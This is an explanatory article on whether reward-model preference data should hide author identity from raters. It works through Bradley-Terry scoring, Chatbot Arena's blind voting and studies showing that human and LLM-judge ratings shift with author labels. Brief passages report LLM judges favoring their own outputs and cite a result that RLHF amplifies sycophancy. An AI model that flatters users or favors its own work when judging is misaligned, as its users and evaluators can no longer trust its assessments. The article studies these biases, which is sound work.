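# Hiding author and rater identity when collecting human preferences for reward models

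## What is hidden, and from whom, when people rate AI answers?

Developers of AI assistants train them partly on human judgments. A person, called the rater, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developers collect many thousands of these choices, called preference labels, and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will pick. They then use its predictions to adjust the assistant. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

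A rater's choice between two texts can depend on who the rater thinks wrote them. Clinical trials address a similar problem by keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received the drug. For preference labels, author blinding withholds from the rater any explicit statement of who produced each answer. Rater anonymity withholds the rater's identity from authors, from other raters or from the people who later use the data. Nobody appears to have compared a reward model trained on blinded labels with one trained on unblinded labels, so the case for either measure relies on related evidence, such as experiments with author names and trials in code review. How far that evidence applies to AI training depends on what raters see on their screens, which varies a good deal between datasets.

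### From a choice to a score

InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is a good example because *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes the formula, excerpts from the instructions to raters and pictures of the screen. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. Four answers make six pairs and nine make 36, and each pair became a preference label unless the two answers were tied.

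The researchers then took a language model and replaced its last layer, so that for a prompt and an answer it put out a single number, the score, instead of more text. To connect scores with choices they used a formula that statisticians know as the Bradley-Terry model, after a paper of 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, P(A preferred to B) is the probability that a rater picks A, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so about 73 raters in 100 should pick A. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same prediction because only the difference matters. This let Ouyang and colleagues shift their scores so that answers written by their own contractors averaged zero. The difference is also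 the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater picks A, here 0.73 to 0.27, so researchers measure shifts in preference in "log-odds".

Training uses the same formula to infer scores from labels. The model starts with poor scores, and each label carries a penalty of −log σ(r_w − r_l), where w is the answer the rater picked and l is the other one. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. The training algorithm shifts the scores to reduce the penalty, and it shifts them more when the label is surprising. A label for A pushes the scores toward A with a strength of 0.27, while a label for B pushes them toward B with a strength of 0.73. If 73 of 100 labels favor A, the pushes balance (73 × 0.27 against 27 × 0.73) and the gap stays at 1. A real reward model rarely gets a hundred labels for the same pair and has to generalize from similar pairs,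 but its scores also settle where they reproduce the frequencies in the labels, whatever caused those frequencies.

Anthropic's researchers checked how well this works in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They plotted how often their reward model (which they call a preference model) agreed with the crowdworkers at each score gap, and overlaid the logistic curve. A model trained only on helpfulness labels followed the curve closely, while one trained on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness labels was slightly underconfident.

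In the last step, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. No rater takes part, so the assistant learns only from the scores. The reward model has no input for what a rater knew or believed about an answer's author, and the labels don't show whether such beliefs influenced the rater's choices.

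Preference labels reflect more than the text being rated. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63%. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness and some from taste. Raters' beliefs about who wrote an answer would add to this noise, but unlike carelessness, which mostly averages out, they could push many raters in the same direction.

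By 2026, reward models trained on human preferences are no longer the only option. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, compute a reward from written criteria, small programs that check such things as length, and an overall grade by a language model, with no human preference labels. Other developers keep the comparisons but replace the human rater with a language model, called an LLM judge. The question of whether to hide the author's identity still arises, because an LLM judge can also read the author's name if the prompt contains it.

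### Which facts a display can withhold

A screen can show raters some facts about who wrote a text while withholding others. The most basic is whether the author is a person or an AI. The screen may also identify the particular person or the model, and so the company that made the model. A person's name or photograph often suggests a gender or nationality too. When OpenAI collected ratings of toxic language, its contractors read that the purpose was to evaluate "our AI models". This was an explicit source label, meaning a statement of authorship that accompanies the text, but it was the same for every output, so raters could not use it to tell which model had written which. The published instructions for the main evaluation mention only "several text outputs".

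Whether raters are anonymous also depends on the audience and the purpose. OpenAI's researchers talked with their contractors in a shared chat room, but they had used anonymized screening results when the company chose which candidates to hire.

Author blinding removes the model's name but can leave other clues to its identity. Sometimes the text itself contains the name, because a user on a chat site can ask a model what it is and the model may reply. Clues can also come from outside the text. Anthropic's crowdworkers told the company that conversations with one class of its models were slower, and Anthropic raised their pay to make up for the lost time. Those models generated a batch of candidate answers, most often 16, and passed on the ones that a reward model scored highest. An attentive worker could infer from a slow session that a different kind of model was in use, but not which of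 two answers came from which model. *InterPol* (Cho and Kim, 2026) shows that anonymous answers from current models can still carry recognizable traces of the model that wrote them.

### Laboratory comparisons

Published screenshots of the tool used by InstructGPT's contractors are fairly good evidence that the standard display hid which model wrote each text. One screen shows a prompt and a text under the heading "Output A", with a seven-point quality scale beside it. A second screen shows the texts side by side for ranking. Neither screen names a model. The screenshots are samples, and the instructions changed during the project, so some contractors may still have learned which model was which.

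Anthropic's crowdworkers rated responses during a conversation, typing a message, choosing one of two responses, and continuing from there. They knew they were talking to an AI, because their task was to ask one for help or, in the other half of the project, to provoke it into saying something harmful. When Anthropic wanted to rank its models against each other, workers chatted with two at once and chose between response "A" and response "B". The raters were much less hidden from Anthropic. About 20 workers had produced roughly 80% of the data when Anthropic picked its preferred group, and it invited those it selected to a Slack channel and corresponded with them by email.

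For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta instead had annotators write a prompt and choose between responses from two variants of the model. It used different variants and varied the randomness settings to make the responses as diverse as possible. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta again sampled responses from two models for each prompt. The models could differ in training data and in strengths, such as coding. *IndoPref* (2025) contains 4,099 human comparisons in Indonesian between answers from five models made by Meta, OpenAI, Google and Cohere.

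The way these three collections made their pairs doesn't show whether they were blinded, because a company can sample from two models and label the answers with either the models' names or just letters. The display matters most for *IndoPref*, where a visible model name would have shown annotators the brand.

In the Llama 3 procedure, after choosing a response, annotators could edit it themselves or prompt the model to improve it. An edited answer has two authors, the model and the annotator. If the same annotator then judged the edited version against the original, author blinding would be impossible however the answers were displayed, because the annotator would know they had helped write one of them.

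*TaP* (2025) takes its preference labels from language models and uses people only as a check. Annotators saw 300 prompts, each with two answers from different models under the headings "Response A" and "Response B", and chose one or declared a tie. Humans agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time, and agreement between a human and a model was as high as 90.33%. The neutral headings were part of this human check, which was not used for training.

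### LM Arena's anonymity rule

Chatbot Arena, later LM Arena and now Arena, is the largest public source of blind comparisons. Anyone can type a prompt on the website and compare two models' answers. According to Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) in *Chatbot Arena*, the site selects two models without naming them, lets the visitor continue the conversation until one seems better, and reveals the names only after the vote. By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast some 240,000 votes.

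The rule still stands in 2026. Arena's *FAQ* states that only votes that people cast while the models are anonymous count toward the ranking. After each vote the site draws new models, even within the same chat, so learning the last pair's names does not reveal the next pair's. In a separate mode called Side by Side, visitors choose the models by name. Those votes do not count toward the ranking, though Arena keeps them for research. Comparing them with the blinded votes would be a poor test of how names affect votes, because people who choose their own models probably differ in their prompts and loyalties from people who accept a random draw. Any gap between the two sets of votes would mix those differences with the effect of the names.

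Anonymity affects Arena's results unusually directly. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry formula to fit one score to each model, whereas a reward model scores each answer. An Arena score is in effect a score for an author, so if voters favored a famous name when they saw it, that bias would raise the model's score on the leaderboard.

The organizers knew early on that hiding the models' names would not be enough. Chiang and colleagues filtered out conversations in which a model's identity came up, using a list of keywords that included GPT, Claude, OpenAI and Anthropic. This filter doesn't address models with a recognizable style. Because the site shows the names after every vote, frequent visitors can learn to associate each style with a model. Recognition experiments would be needed to measure how much they learn.

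Some models' names stay hidden even after the vote. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, allows companies to test unreleased models under an anonymous label and receive the results privately. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 such variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4, and argued that testing many variants and publishing the best result gives a company an unfair advantage. When they tried this with two identical copies of one model, the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069. The gap was within the margin of error, yet four other models landed between them. Several members of the team work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. Arena now marks the score of a model it tested before release as preliminary until the model has enough new votes. The votes in these tests were blind throughout,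 and the bias that worried Singh and colleagues entered afterwards, when a company that knew the names chose which scores to publish.

People who use Arena's released voting data can see which model wrote each answer, which raters could not see when they voted. In a March 2024 policy, LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, committed to periodically releasing 20% of its votes, each with the prompt, the answers and the identity of the model behind each answer. Arena data is also used for training. When Singh and colleagues raised its share of a fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70%, the resulting model's win rate on a test that resembles Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They trained directly on example conversations rather than through a reward model, so the experiment shows that Arena data is valuable to developers but does not test how the votes work as preference labels.

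The public log identifies voters by a scrambled code derived from their network address. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, used the codes to follow individual anonymous voters through 1.26 million votes. They looked only at models that had not changed. In 14 model pairs that voters judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" verdicts rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and the same voters grew harsher over time. Votes for the stronger model over the weaker one showed no trend in 2024. The voters' standards changed even though model names were hidden in all of these votes.

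### Public votes

Some preference data comes from people who never meant to rate anything for an AI company. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset contains pairs of replies to the same question on the discussion site Reddit, with the more upvoted reply labeled as the preferred answer. Developers have made similar pairs from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites.

Reddit and Stack Exchange reverse the usual laboratory arrangement by showing who wrote an answer and hiding who voted on it. Reddit ordinarily shows a username beside each comment, and Stack Exchange shows the author's name with a reputation score that summarizes how well their earlier posts did. Both sites publish vote totals but keep individual votes private. In Anthropic's project, the company knew who its raters were, including their email addresses, but the answers they compared in its model rankings were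 identified by letters.

The author's name is then usually dropped before the data reaches the model. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reprints a prompt for a judge model that had to predict Reddit votes. The prompt contains the question and two answers, but no field for a username. A model given this prompt has only the text to predict from, even when people voted for an answer because they recognized its author's name. Removing usernames from a finished dataset of this kind may protect the authors' privacy, but it does not blind the raters to authorship, because they could see the names when they voted.

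### When both answers have the same author

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, author blinding can change a rater's choice only if the two answers have different authors or the rater thinks they do. Suppose that raters like a certain model, and that seeing its name adds 0.4 to the value they give an answer. If both answers carry the name, the difference in value is (1.5 + 0.4) − (0.5 + 0.4) = 1, the same as without the names, and 73 raters in 100 still pick A. If only A carries the name, the difference rises to 1.4, and 80 in 100 pick A.

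This argument has two gaps. First, it assumes that the name adds the same amount to a good answer and a bad one. A rater might instead forgive a trusted model's mistakes, which would help the worse answer more. Second, it covers only comparisons. A rater who says "both are bad" or gives a grade from one to seven is judging answers against their own standard, and a name that raises both answers equally can bring both up to that standard. Chen and colleagues model the Arena vote this way, with a threshold that the better answer must reach.

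For plain comparisons, though, the effect of hiding the author depends heavily on where the pairs come from, and many come from a single model. Anthropic's core dataset, with 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness, used only one model. Two later batches, from the slower models and from newly trained ones, added 54,000 and 22,000, so a little over half of the collection comes from the single-model phase. Showing or hiding that model's name could hardly have changed which answer won, unless workers imagined they were comparing two different models. OpenAI's comparisons came mostly from models at one stage of its training process and partly from models at the next, so the answers in a pair came from the same model or closely related ones. The Llama, Arena and Reddit pairs normally compare answers by different authors, so showing names could make more difference there.

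The question of whether the author is a person or an AI hardly arises in the laboratory data. Anthropic trained its reward models only on text from models. It did run one evaluation in which professional writers composed the assistant's side of a conversation and crowdworkers compared their replies with the model's. The workers preferred the model about 57% of the time, but *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* advises treating this result with caution. A 57% preference is a lead of 0.28 in log-odds. If knowing that a person had written one of the replies shifted raters' preferences by that much, it would be enough to create or erase such a lead.

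## How much does being told the author change a preference?

Suppose 60% of raters prefer a person's text to an AI model's text when both are correctly labeled. The person may have written the better text, or the raters may favor people. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by showing the same pair to two other groups of raters, one with no labels and one with the labels swapped. If raters respond only to the texts, all three groups will choose the person's text equally often. If they respond only to the labels, the share choosing the person's text will fall from 60% with correct labels to 40% with swapped ones.

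Comparing correct labels with no labels gives an estimate of the label effect, but the estimate is open to doubt for two reasons. First, a correct label can lead a rater to notice something real in the text. Someone who knows that a person wrote a story may look for a personal detail, find one, and like the story better for it. When the labels are swapped, that detail is in the story labeled as AI-written, so it no longer helps the story that raters think a person wrote. Second, raters who see no labels may guess who wrote each text and let their guesses affect their choices. Some researchers therefore report the gap between correct and swapped labels, which counts the label effect twice because the favored label moves from one text to the other.

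### Human and AI labels on everyday writing

*Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024) tested all three conditions on three writing tasks. For each task, the researchers took 200 human-written texts from an existing dataset: introductions to Wikipedia articles, short summaries of news stories, or persuasive paragraphs on topics such as whether social media should verify users' identities. In August 2024, they had GPT-4o, Claude 2 and a small Llama 3.1 model rephrase the introductions, summarize the same stories and argue for the same claims. This produced 600 pairs per task, each with one human text and one AI text of similar length.

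Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, then chose the more readable introduction, the clearer and more relevant summary, or the paragraph that better supported its claim. Three workers judged each pair in each condition, giving 16,200 ratings. No worker could take part in more than one condition of the same task, so none saw the same text under two labels. The shares of workers who chose the human-written text were as follows.

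| Task | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| Summarization | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Persuasion | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

Without labels, workers slightly preferred the AI texts in every task. A clear majority preferred the human text when the labels were correct, and an even larger majority preferred the AI text when the labels were swapped so that it was marked "Human Generated". In rephrasing, the labels moved the share by 16 points in one direction and 17 in the other. The shifts were less even in summarization, where swapping the labels moved the share by more than 21 points. The pattern held for each of the three AI models.

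The "over 30%" preference for human labels in the paper's abstract is a relative increase, not 30 percentage points. The rise from 48.8% to 64.8% is 16 points, or about 33% of 48.8. By the same calculation, the relative rise is 35% for summarization and 30% for persuasion, although the paper's text gives 26.1% for persuasion. In log-odds, the 16-point rise is about 0.66, more than twice the 0.28 by which Anthropic's model led professional writers in the company's own evaluation.

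Two features of the study affect how to interpret these results. The workers without labels had to guess which text a human had written before they chose, so they were also thinking about authorship. However, their guesses were close to chance, so any preference for the text they thought was human would have helped both kinds of text almost equally. The unlabeled results also show that the texts were close in quality on average. Workers with no strong reason to prefer either text may have relied on the label, and they might have ignored it if one answer had been plainly wrong.

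Zhu and colleagues warn that human feedback of this kind could train AI systems to satisfy biased expectations, but they did not test this by training a model.

### Literary style

Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) tells one trivial story, about a quarrel on a bus, in 99 styles. For *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) took 30 of these from Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the basic story in the same 30 styles. They asked 556 people which version better matched each style. Participants who weren't shown author labels saw the versions marked only "A" and "B", and their instructions didn't mention AI, so this baseline is cleaner than the one on Mechanical Turk.

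In Haverals and Martin's study, people who saw no labels chose the AI version 55.3% of the time. The share fell to 47.8% among people who saw correct labels and rose to 61.5% among those who saw swapped ones. That 13.7-point gap between correct and swapped labels compares with 33 points in the rephrasing task of Zhu and colleagues. Haverals and Martin asked a narrower question, about matching a named style, which may have kept people's attention on the text. But the studies differ in so many other ways that it is hard to establish why the labels had a smaller effect.

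The labels complicate the result because they differed in more than whether the author was human. One was "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and the other was "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". A reader could favor the first out of respect for a famous author, or because "written" sounds better than "generated". Haverals and Martin found the same pattern with the plainer labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", but they tested those only on LLM judges. The results from people therefore can't separate the effect of human authorship from the effect of Queneau's name.

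Labels affected the LLM judges much more than the people, and this was true of each of the 13 models. On average, the models chose the AI version 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with correct labels and 64.1% with swapped labels, a gap of 34.3 points between correct and swapped labels. In a second experiment, 14 models judged stories written by all 14, again paired with Queneau's, and the gap was 25.8 points. Developers who replace human raters with LLM judges therefore have at least as much reason to keep source labels out of the prompt.

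The reasons the judges gave also often changed with the labels. For the Cockney version, Wright had respelled nearly every word to imitate the accent, while GPT-4 had mostly added slang. The judges chose GPT-4's version in 9 of 39 runs with correct labels and in 35 of 39 when it was labeled as human-written. Human participants' preferences shifted by only 11.6 points on the same pair. With correct labels, Claude 3.5 Haiku praised Wright's "extensive phonetic representation". With swapped labels, Claude Sonnet 4 called her text "nearly incomprehensible". Such explanations come after the choice and may not describe how the model made it, but they show that the judges could give plausible reasons for choosing either version.

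One exercise, writing a lipogram without the letter "e", produced the opposite result in people. Wright's version follows the rule, but GPT-4's breaks it nine times. People chose GPT-4's version less often when it was labeled human (6 of 33) than when it was labeled AI (12 of 31). With so few people, the difference could be due to chance, but it is consistent with the idea that an obvious error can outweigh a label. The LLM judges chose GPT-4's version more often when it was labeled human (63.9% of runs) than when it was labeled AI (28.9%).

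Haverals and Martin suggest that models may have learned the bias against AI writing from their training, including from the preference data used to align them. Their experiments tested only the judgments of finished models, so they cannot separate the effect of preference data from that of the far larger body of ordinary text the models were trained on.

### Mistakes behind a human label

When one text in a pair is labeled human and the other AI, preferences may shift toward the text labeled human because raters score it higher or because they score the text labeled AI lower. Ratings of single texts can distinguish these two effects if some raters see no label.

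Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 people in the United States to rate the logic of comments on news stories from one to five. Each person read 32 comments, half of which contained a fallacy such as a hasty generalization or an appeal to tradition. All the comments came from one dataset and were written by people with AI assistance. For all 32 comments, each participant either saw the same author label (a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance, or an AI with human assistance) or saw no label. The study had no swapped condition because the same comments appeared under every label.

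Fallacious comments scored 2.40 without a label, 2.53 with the AI label and 3.35 with the human label. Those labeled "human with AI assistance" scored 3.37, about the same as "human", while those labeled "AI with human assistance" scored 2.59. In this experiment, the human label raised ratings by nearly a full point, and the AI label barely changed them.

Only the bad arguments got that credit. People rated sound comments about the same under every label, at an average of 3.84, so the difference between sound and fallacious comments was roughly 1.4 points without a label but only about half a point with the human label. In the simple Bradley-Terry case, an AI model's name cancels out when both answers come from that model. If raters gave a trusted model's bad answers the same kind of credit, the name would not cancel out, and showing it would make raters distinguish less between the model's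 good and bad answers. This is an inference, because nobody in the experiment compared two comments directly.

People who saw the human label or "human with AI assistance" finished in about 25 minutes instead of 28. Nahar and colleagues take this as a sign that these participants relied on the label and read less carefully. The proportion of fallacies was higher than most readers would see on a real news site, and participants had just read a short introduction to the subject.

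The three LLM judges in the study, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave nearly the same ratings under every label. Labels affected the LLM judges of literary style much more. Logic may leave less room for interpretation than style, but the lipogram had a rule that judges could check, and they still followed the label. The difference may also be due to the newer models or the switch from paired choices to single ratings.

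### Usernames on a news site

A source label can name a particular person instead of a kind of author. In *Identity effects in social media*, Taylor, Muchnik and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of usernames on a social news site. According to MIT Sloan, the site resembles Reddit, and the experiment ran for 89 weeks with nearly 350,000 comments by 3,725 people. More than 6,400 viewers took part. The researchers randomly showed or hid the username for each viewer and each comment. In an early summary, *New Working Paper*, Taylor (2014) reports that each comment's username was hidden from 5% of viewers. Because the same comment appeared with and without its author's name, differences in quality cannot explain a difference in votes.

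Names made viewers vote faster, and they made votes depend more on the commenter's reputation, past output and previous exchanges of votes with the viewer. The abstract says that identity cues account for "between 28% and 61% of the variation in voting associated with" these characteristics. The second half of that phrase matters, because the percentages do not describe all variation in votes. They come from a regression, a statistical model that estimates how votes change with several factors at once. For reputation it has this form:

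vote = a·R + d·D + g·D·R + other terms

R is the commenter's reputation, and D is 1 if the viewer saw the name and 0 otherwise. The coefficient a measures how strongly reputation is associated with votes when the name is hidden. It need not be zero, because people with good reputations may write better comments. d is the effect of showing a name regardless of reputation, and g measures how much stronger the association between reputation and votes becomes when the viewer sees the name.

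For upvotes, the association with reputation was 0.424 with the name hidden (a), and showing the name added 0.163 (g). The visible name therefore contributed 28% of the total association of 0.587. For downvotes, a was −0.129 and g was −0.199, so the visible name contributed 61%. Both percentages are shares of the association between reputation and votes. The models behind them explain only about 7% of the variation in upvotes and 4% of the variation in downvotes, so names could not account for 28% to 61% of the total variation in votes.

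Chand, Weiß and Gutzeit (2024), in *A Comment on Identity Effects in Social Media*, obtained the data and reran the original code. They confirmed the main results with slightly different coefficients, and a second statistical method gave similar estimates. However, they misread the results in their introduction, where they attribute over half of the differences in people's voting decisions to identity cues. The calculations at the end of their paper show the correct meaning.

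The correction is also smaller than the new headline range of 15% to 60% suggests. For votes alone, the new calculations give 26% to 60%, almost the same as the original 28% to 61%. The 15% is for replies to comments, which the original range left out and for which the original figure was 25%.

One of the six ratios for votes has a further problem: it combines two effects with opposite signs, so it isn't a share of anything. People who posted a lot received fewer upvotes when their names were hidden (−0.207), and showing their names offset part of this disadvantage (+0.127). The published figure of 38% comes from dividing 0.127 by the sum of the two coefficients with their signs ignored. The coefficients are more informative here than the percentages. They show that visible names removed somewhat more than half of the disadvantage.

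In preference data built from public votes, such as the Reddit pairs, a comment by a well-regarded user could therefore beat an equally good one by an unknown user. Taylor and colleagues also simulated a site that used votes on anonymized comments as one signal for ranking, and found that this might improve the quality of what the site displays. They did not test the change on the live site.

### Names of competing AI models

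Laboratory preference data mostly pairs one AI model's answer with another's, so the most useful experiment would show the models' real names to a random subset of raters, hide them from the rest, and record which answers each group prefers. No published study of human raters appears to have done this.

The closest study with real names is small and has no blind condition. Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction*, had 24 undergraduates compare answers by GPT, Gemini and Claude to ten questions about digital circuits. The students knew which model had written each answer and chose which two models to compare. Thota and colleagues deliberately allowed this to capture the influence of familiar brands. The students preferred GPT most often. On the first seven questions, no model's answer matched the official solution, yet the students called a wrong answer correct in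 68% of their judgments.

Some of that confidence could come from trust in the brand, but it could also come from a fluent and well-organized explanation. The study had no group that saw the same answers without names, so we can't separate the two effects. The students could also pick the models, which adds the same problem as in Arena's Side by Side mode.

In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) randomly assigned invented names to a chatbot. In April 2026, 403 American adults debated either government surveillance or social media with it. Half read that it was "DiscoveryAI", from an American company, and half that it was "ZhengheAI", from a Chinese one. Everyone actually talked to GPT-4o, which argued against the participant's opinion for three rounds.

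People changed their minds by similar amounts under both names. Before the conversation, they had less trust in the Chinese chatbot's benevolence and integrity, but about the same trust in its competence. The result shows that people can trust a source less and still accept its arguments. It is weaker evidence about preference labels, because participants never chose between answers, and a made-up name indicates a nationality but isn't tied to past experience, as ChatGPT or Claude would be.

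*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) tested this with LLM judges instead of people. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each wrote a blog post for each of ten titles, then picked the best post for each title with the models' names hidden, correct or swapped. Claude picked its own posts 46.7% of the time without names, 60% with correct names, and 18.5% when its posts carried Gemini's name. Gemini picked its own posts 45.3% of the time without names and 11.3% with them. Ten titles are too few for precise estimates, but shifts this large would be unlikely if the judges were ignoring the names.

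A larger test found that showing names made little difference to how much judges favored their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked eight answers to each of 200 medical questions. The bias toward a judge's own answers was 1.240 on the study's scale when names were hidden, and showing the names reduced it by 0.094, or about 8%. This is compatible with the blog-post experiment, in which correct names made Claude favor itself more but made ChatGPT and especially Gemini favor themselves less. Names can therefore reduce self-preference on average while still moving votes from one model to another, which the medical result does not rule out.

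### Small, absent and reversed effects

The text can affect ratings more than the author label does. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 500 participants rated advice written by people and by a language model. Half saw AI labels and half saw human labels, regardless of the true author. Human labels raised the average quality rating from 3.60 to 3.91. Advice written by the model averaged 4.05, against 3.46 for advice written by people. The difference between true authors was 0.53 standard deviations, about twice the difference between labels (0.26). Two further comparisons of the labels had p-values of 0.04 and 0.012, which missed the study's strict threshold for significance but would have passed the usual one.

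The balance between label and text was very different on Mechanical Turk, where raters chose the unlabeled texts almost equally often and the labels determined many of the choices. A label's influence relative to the text depends partly on how different the texts are, so no single percentage from these experiments will apply to every set of answers.

*AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) found that labelling messages as AI-assisted or not had no significant effect on how people judged their tone, clarity or ability to convey intent. Average ratings were lower for messages labelled as AI-assisted, which is the direction other studies would predict. The study could have missed a small effect, so its title is stronger than the data justify.

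Author labels may also matter less when researchers measure how a text affects readers instead of how readers judge it. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI generated label on political messages* describes an experiment in which people read a message about a public policy and were told that an AI wrote it, that a human expert wrote it, or nothing about the author. The messages moved support for the policy by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the label made no significant difference. But when Zhu and colleagues asked which of two persuasive paragraphs better supported its claim, correct labels moved the choice by about 15 points. Collecting preferences for a reward model resembles the second task, because raters judge the text.

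In *LLM-Generated Tips Rival Expert-Created Tips in Helping Students Answer Quantum-Computing Questions* (2024), students scored higher on the questions when the tip they received was labeled "LLM-generated", whether an expert or an LLM had written it. The paper's explanation is that students read those tips more carefully because they were curious about AI or suspicious of it. That would be the opposite of the human label's effect in the fallacy experiment, where people finished sooner and missed more errors. However, the students' scores measure how well they used a tip, and they could have learned more from the AI-labeled tips without liking them better.

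## How does a preference for an author end up in a reward model?

Author labels change what raters choose, but a reward model receives only the two texts and the choice. It can therefore learn the raters' bias only if some feature of the texts correlates with the author. The calculation below applies the Bradley-Terry formula to data from the label experiments to show how large the effect might be. It is only an illustration, because the researchers who ran those experiments did not fit the formula or train a reward model.

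### A label term in the formula

Suppose raters value each text at its score plus a bonus for its label, h for "human" and a for "AI". Let Δ be the score of the AI model's text minus the score of the person's text. With correct labels, raters act on a difference of Δ + a − h. With swapped labels they act on Δ + h − a, and without labels on Δ alone. If β stands for h − a, one formula covers all three conditions:

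P(AI text chosen) = σ(Δ + βs)

Here s is −1 for correct labels, 0 for no labels and +1 for swapped labels, and β is the label effect in log-odds.

Participants in Haverals and Martin's experiment chose GPT-4's version 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5% when they were swapped. In log-odds, these shares are −0.09 and 0.47. Their average gives Δ ≈ 0.19, and half the difference between them gives β ≈ 0.28. This calculation doesn't use the choices of participants who saw no labels, so those choices can test the formula. It predicts that they would choose GPT-4's version σ(0.19) ≈ 54.7% of the time, and they chose it 55.3% of the time.

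The same steps give values for the LLM judges in that experiment and for the three writing tasks of Zhu and colleagues.

| Raters and task | Δ | β | AI share without labels, predicted | AI share without labels, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, literary style | 0.19 | 0.28 | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| LLM judges, literary style | −0.14 | 0.72 | 46.5% | 49.4% |
| People, rephrasing | 0.08 | 0.69 | 52.0% | 51.2% |
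| People, summarization | 0.37 | 0.81 | 59.2% | 55.0% |
| People, persuasion | 0.10 | 0.67 | 52.6% | 51.1% |

The prediction is furthest off for summarization, possibly because the workers who saw no labels had to guess which text was human-written before choosing. They guessed correctly about 57% of the time in summarization and about 50% in the other two tasks. If they had treated their guesses as labels, the formula would predict an AI share of 55.3% for summarization, close to the observed 55.0%. This explanation comes after the fact, but it suggests that removing a label doesn't remove its effect if raters can partly work out the author.

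With correct labels, raters act on the difference Δ − β. For literary style this is 0.19 − 0.28 = −0.09, so the preference switches from GPT-4's version to the human one. A reward model that reproduced these choices would score the human version slightly higher, while one that reproduced the unlabeled choices would score it lower. The reversal is less certain than the shift, because the 47.8% share choosing GPT-4's version is not statistically distinguishable from an even split. In the rephrasing task, the learned gap would be −0.61, which clearly favors the human text.

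More generally, a label reverses the order of two texts when the text it disfavors leads by less than β. A β of 0.28 can reverse a pair in which that text would win up to 57% of unlabeled votes, and a β of 0.69 can reverse one in which it would win up to 67%. These figures assume that β is the same for every pair. The label may have less influence when one text contains an obvious error, but a β computed from pooled percentages probably understates the label's effect on close pairs, because the pool includes lopsided pairs in which few votes could change.

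### Which label effects reach the scores

When both answers have the same author and raters know it, β cancels. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a parallel result for another bias, raters' tendency to reward answers that agree with the user's mistaken beliefs. Only comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects the user can change the gap between the scores of the two kinds of answer. By the same reasoning, comparisons between two answers from one model can't teach a reward model to favor that model over another. They might even help correct such a bias, because when two answers by the same author differ in style, the raters' choice shows how much they value the style apart from the author's name.

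The outcome is different if the answers have different authors but the texts contain no trace of who wrote them. Suppose the better answer in each pair leads by 1 on the text alone, and raters favor one author by β = 0.69. If that author wrote the better answer in half of the pairs, the lead in those pairs is 1.69, and raters pick the better answer 84% of the time. In the other half, the lead is 0.31, and they pick it 58% of the time. A reward model that can't distinguish the two kinds of pair learns the average, 71%, which corresponds to a lead of 0.90. The label effect acts as noise, shrinking the lead by about a tenth but leaving the better answer ahead. With a β of 0.28, the lead would shrink only to 0.98.

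*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) treats a preference for an author as a case of "hidden context", meaning anything that influences raters but is invisible to the reward model. It proves that Bradley-Terry training averages over hidden context by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average probability of beating the others. A reward model might still memorize inflated scores for a favored author's answers in the training data, but it could not extend that inflation to new answers.

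If the favored author has a recognizable style, the reward model can learn to give the bonus to that style. When a feature appears in all of that author's texts and no one else's, adding β to the score of every text with the feature reproduces the raters' choices. Training therefore pushes the scores in that direction, and a new answer with the feature gets the bonus whoever wrote it. If the feature matches the author only some of the time, the bonus will be smaller.

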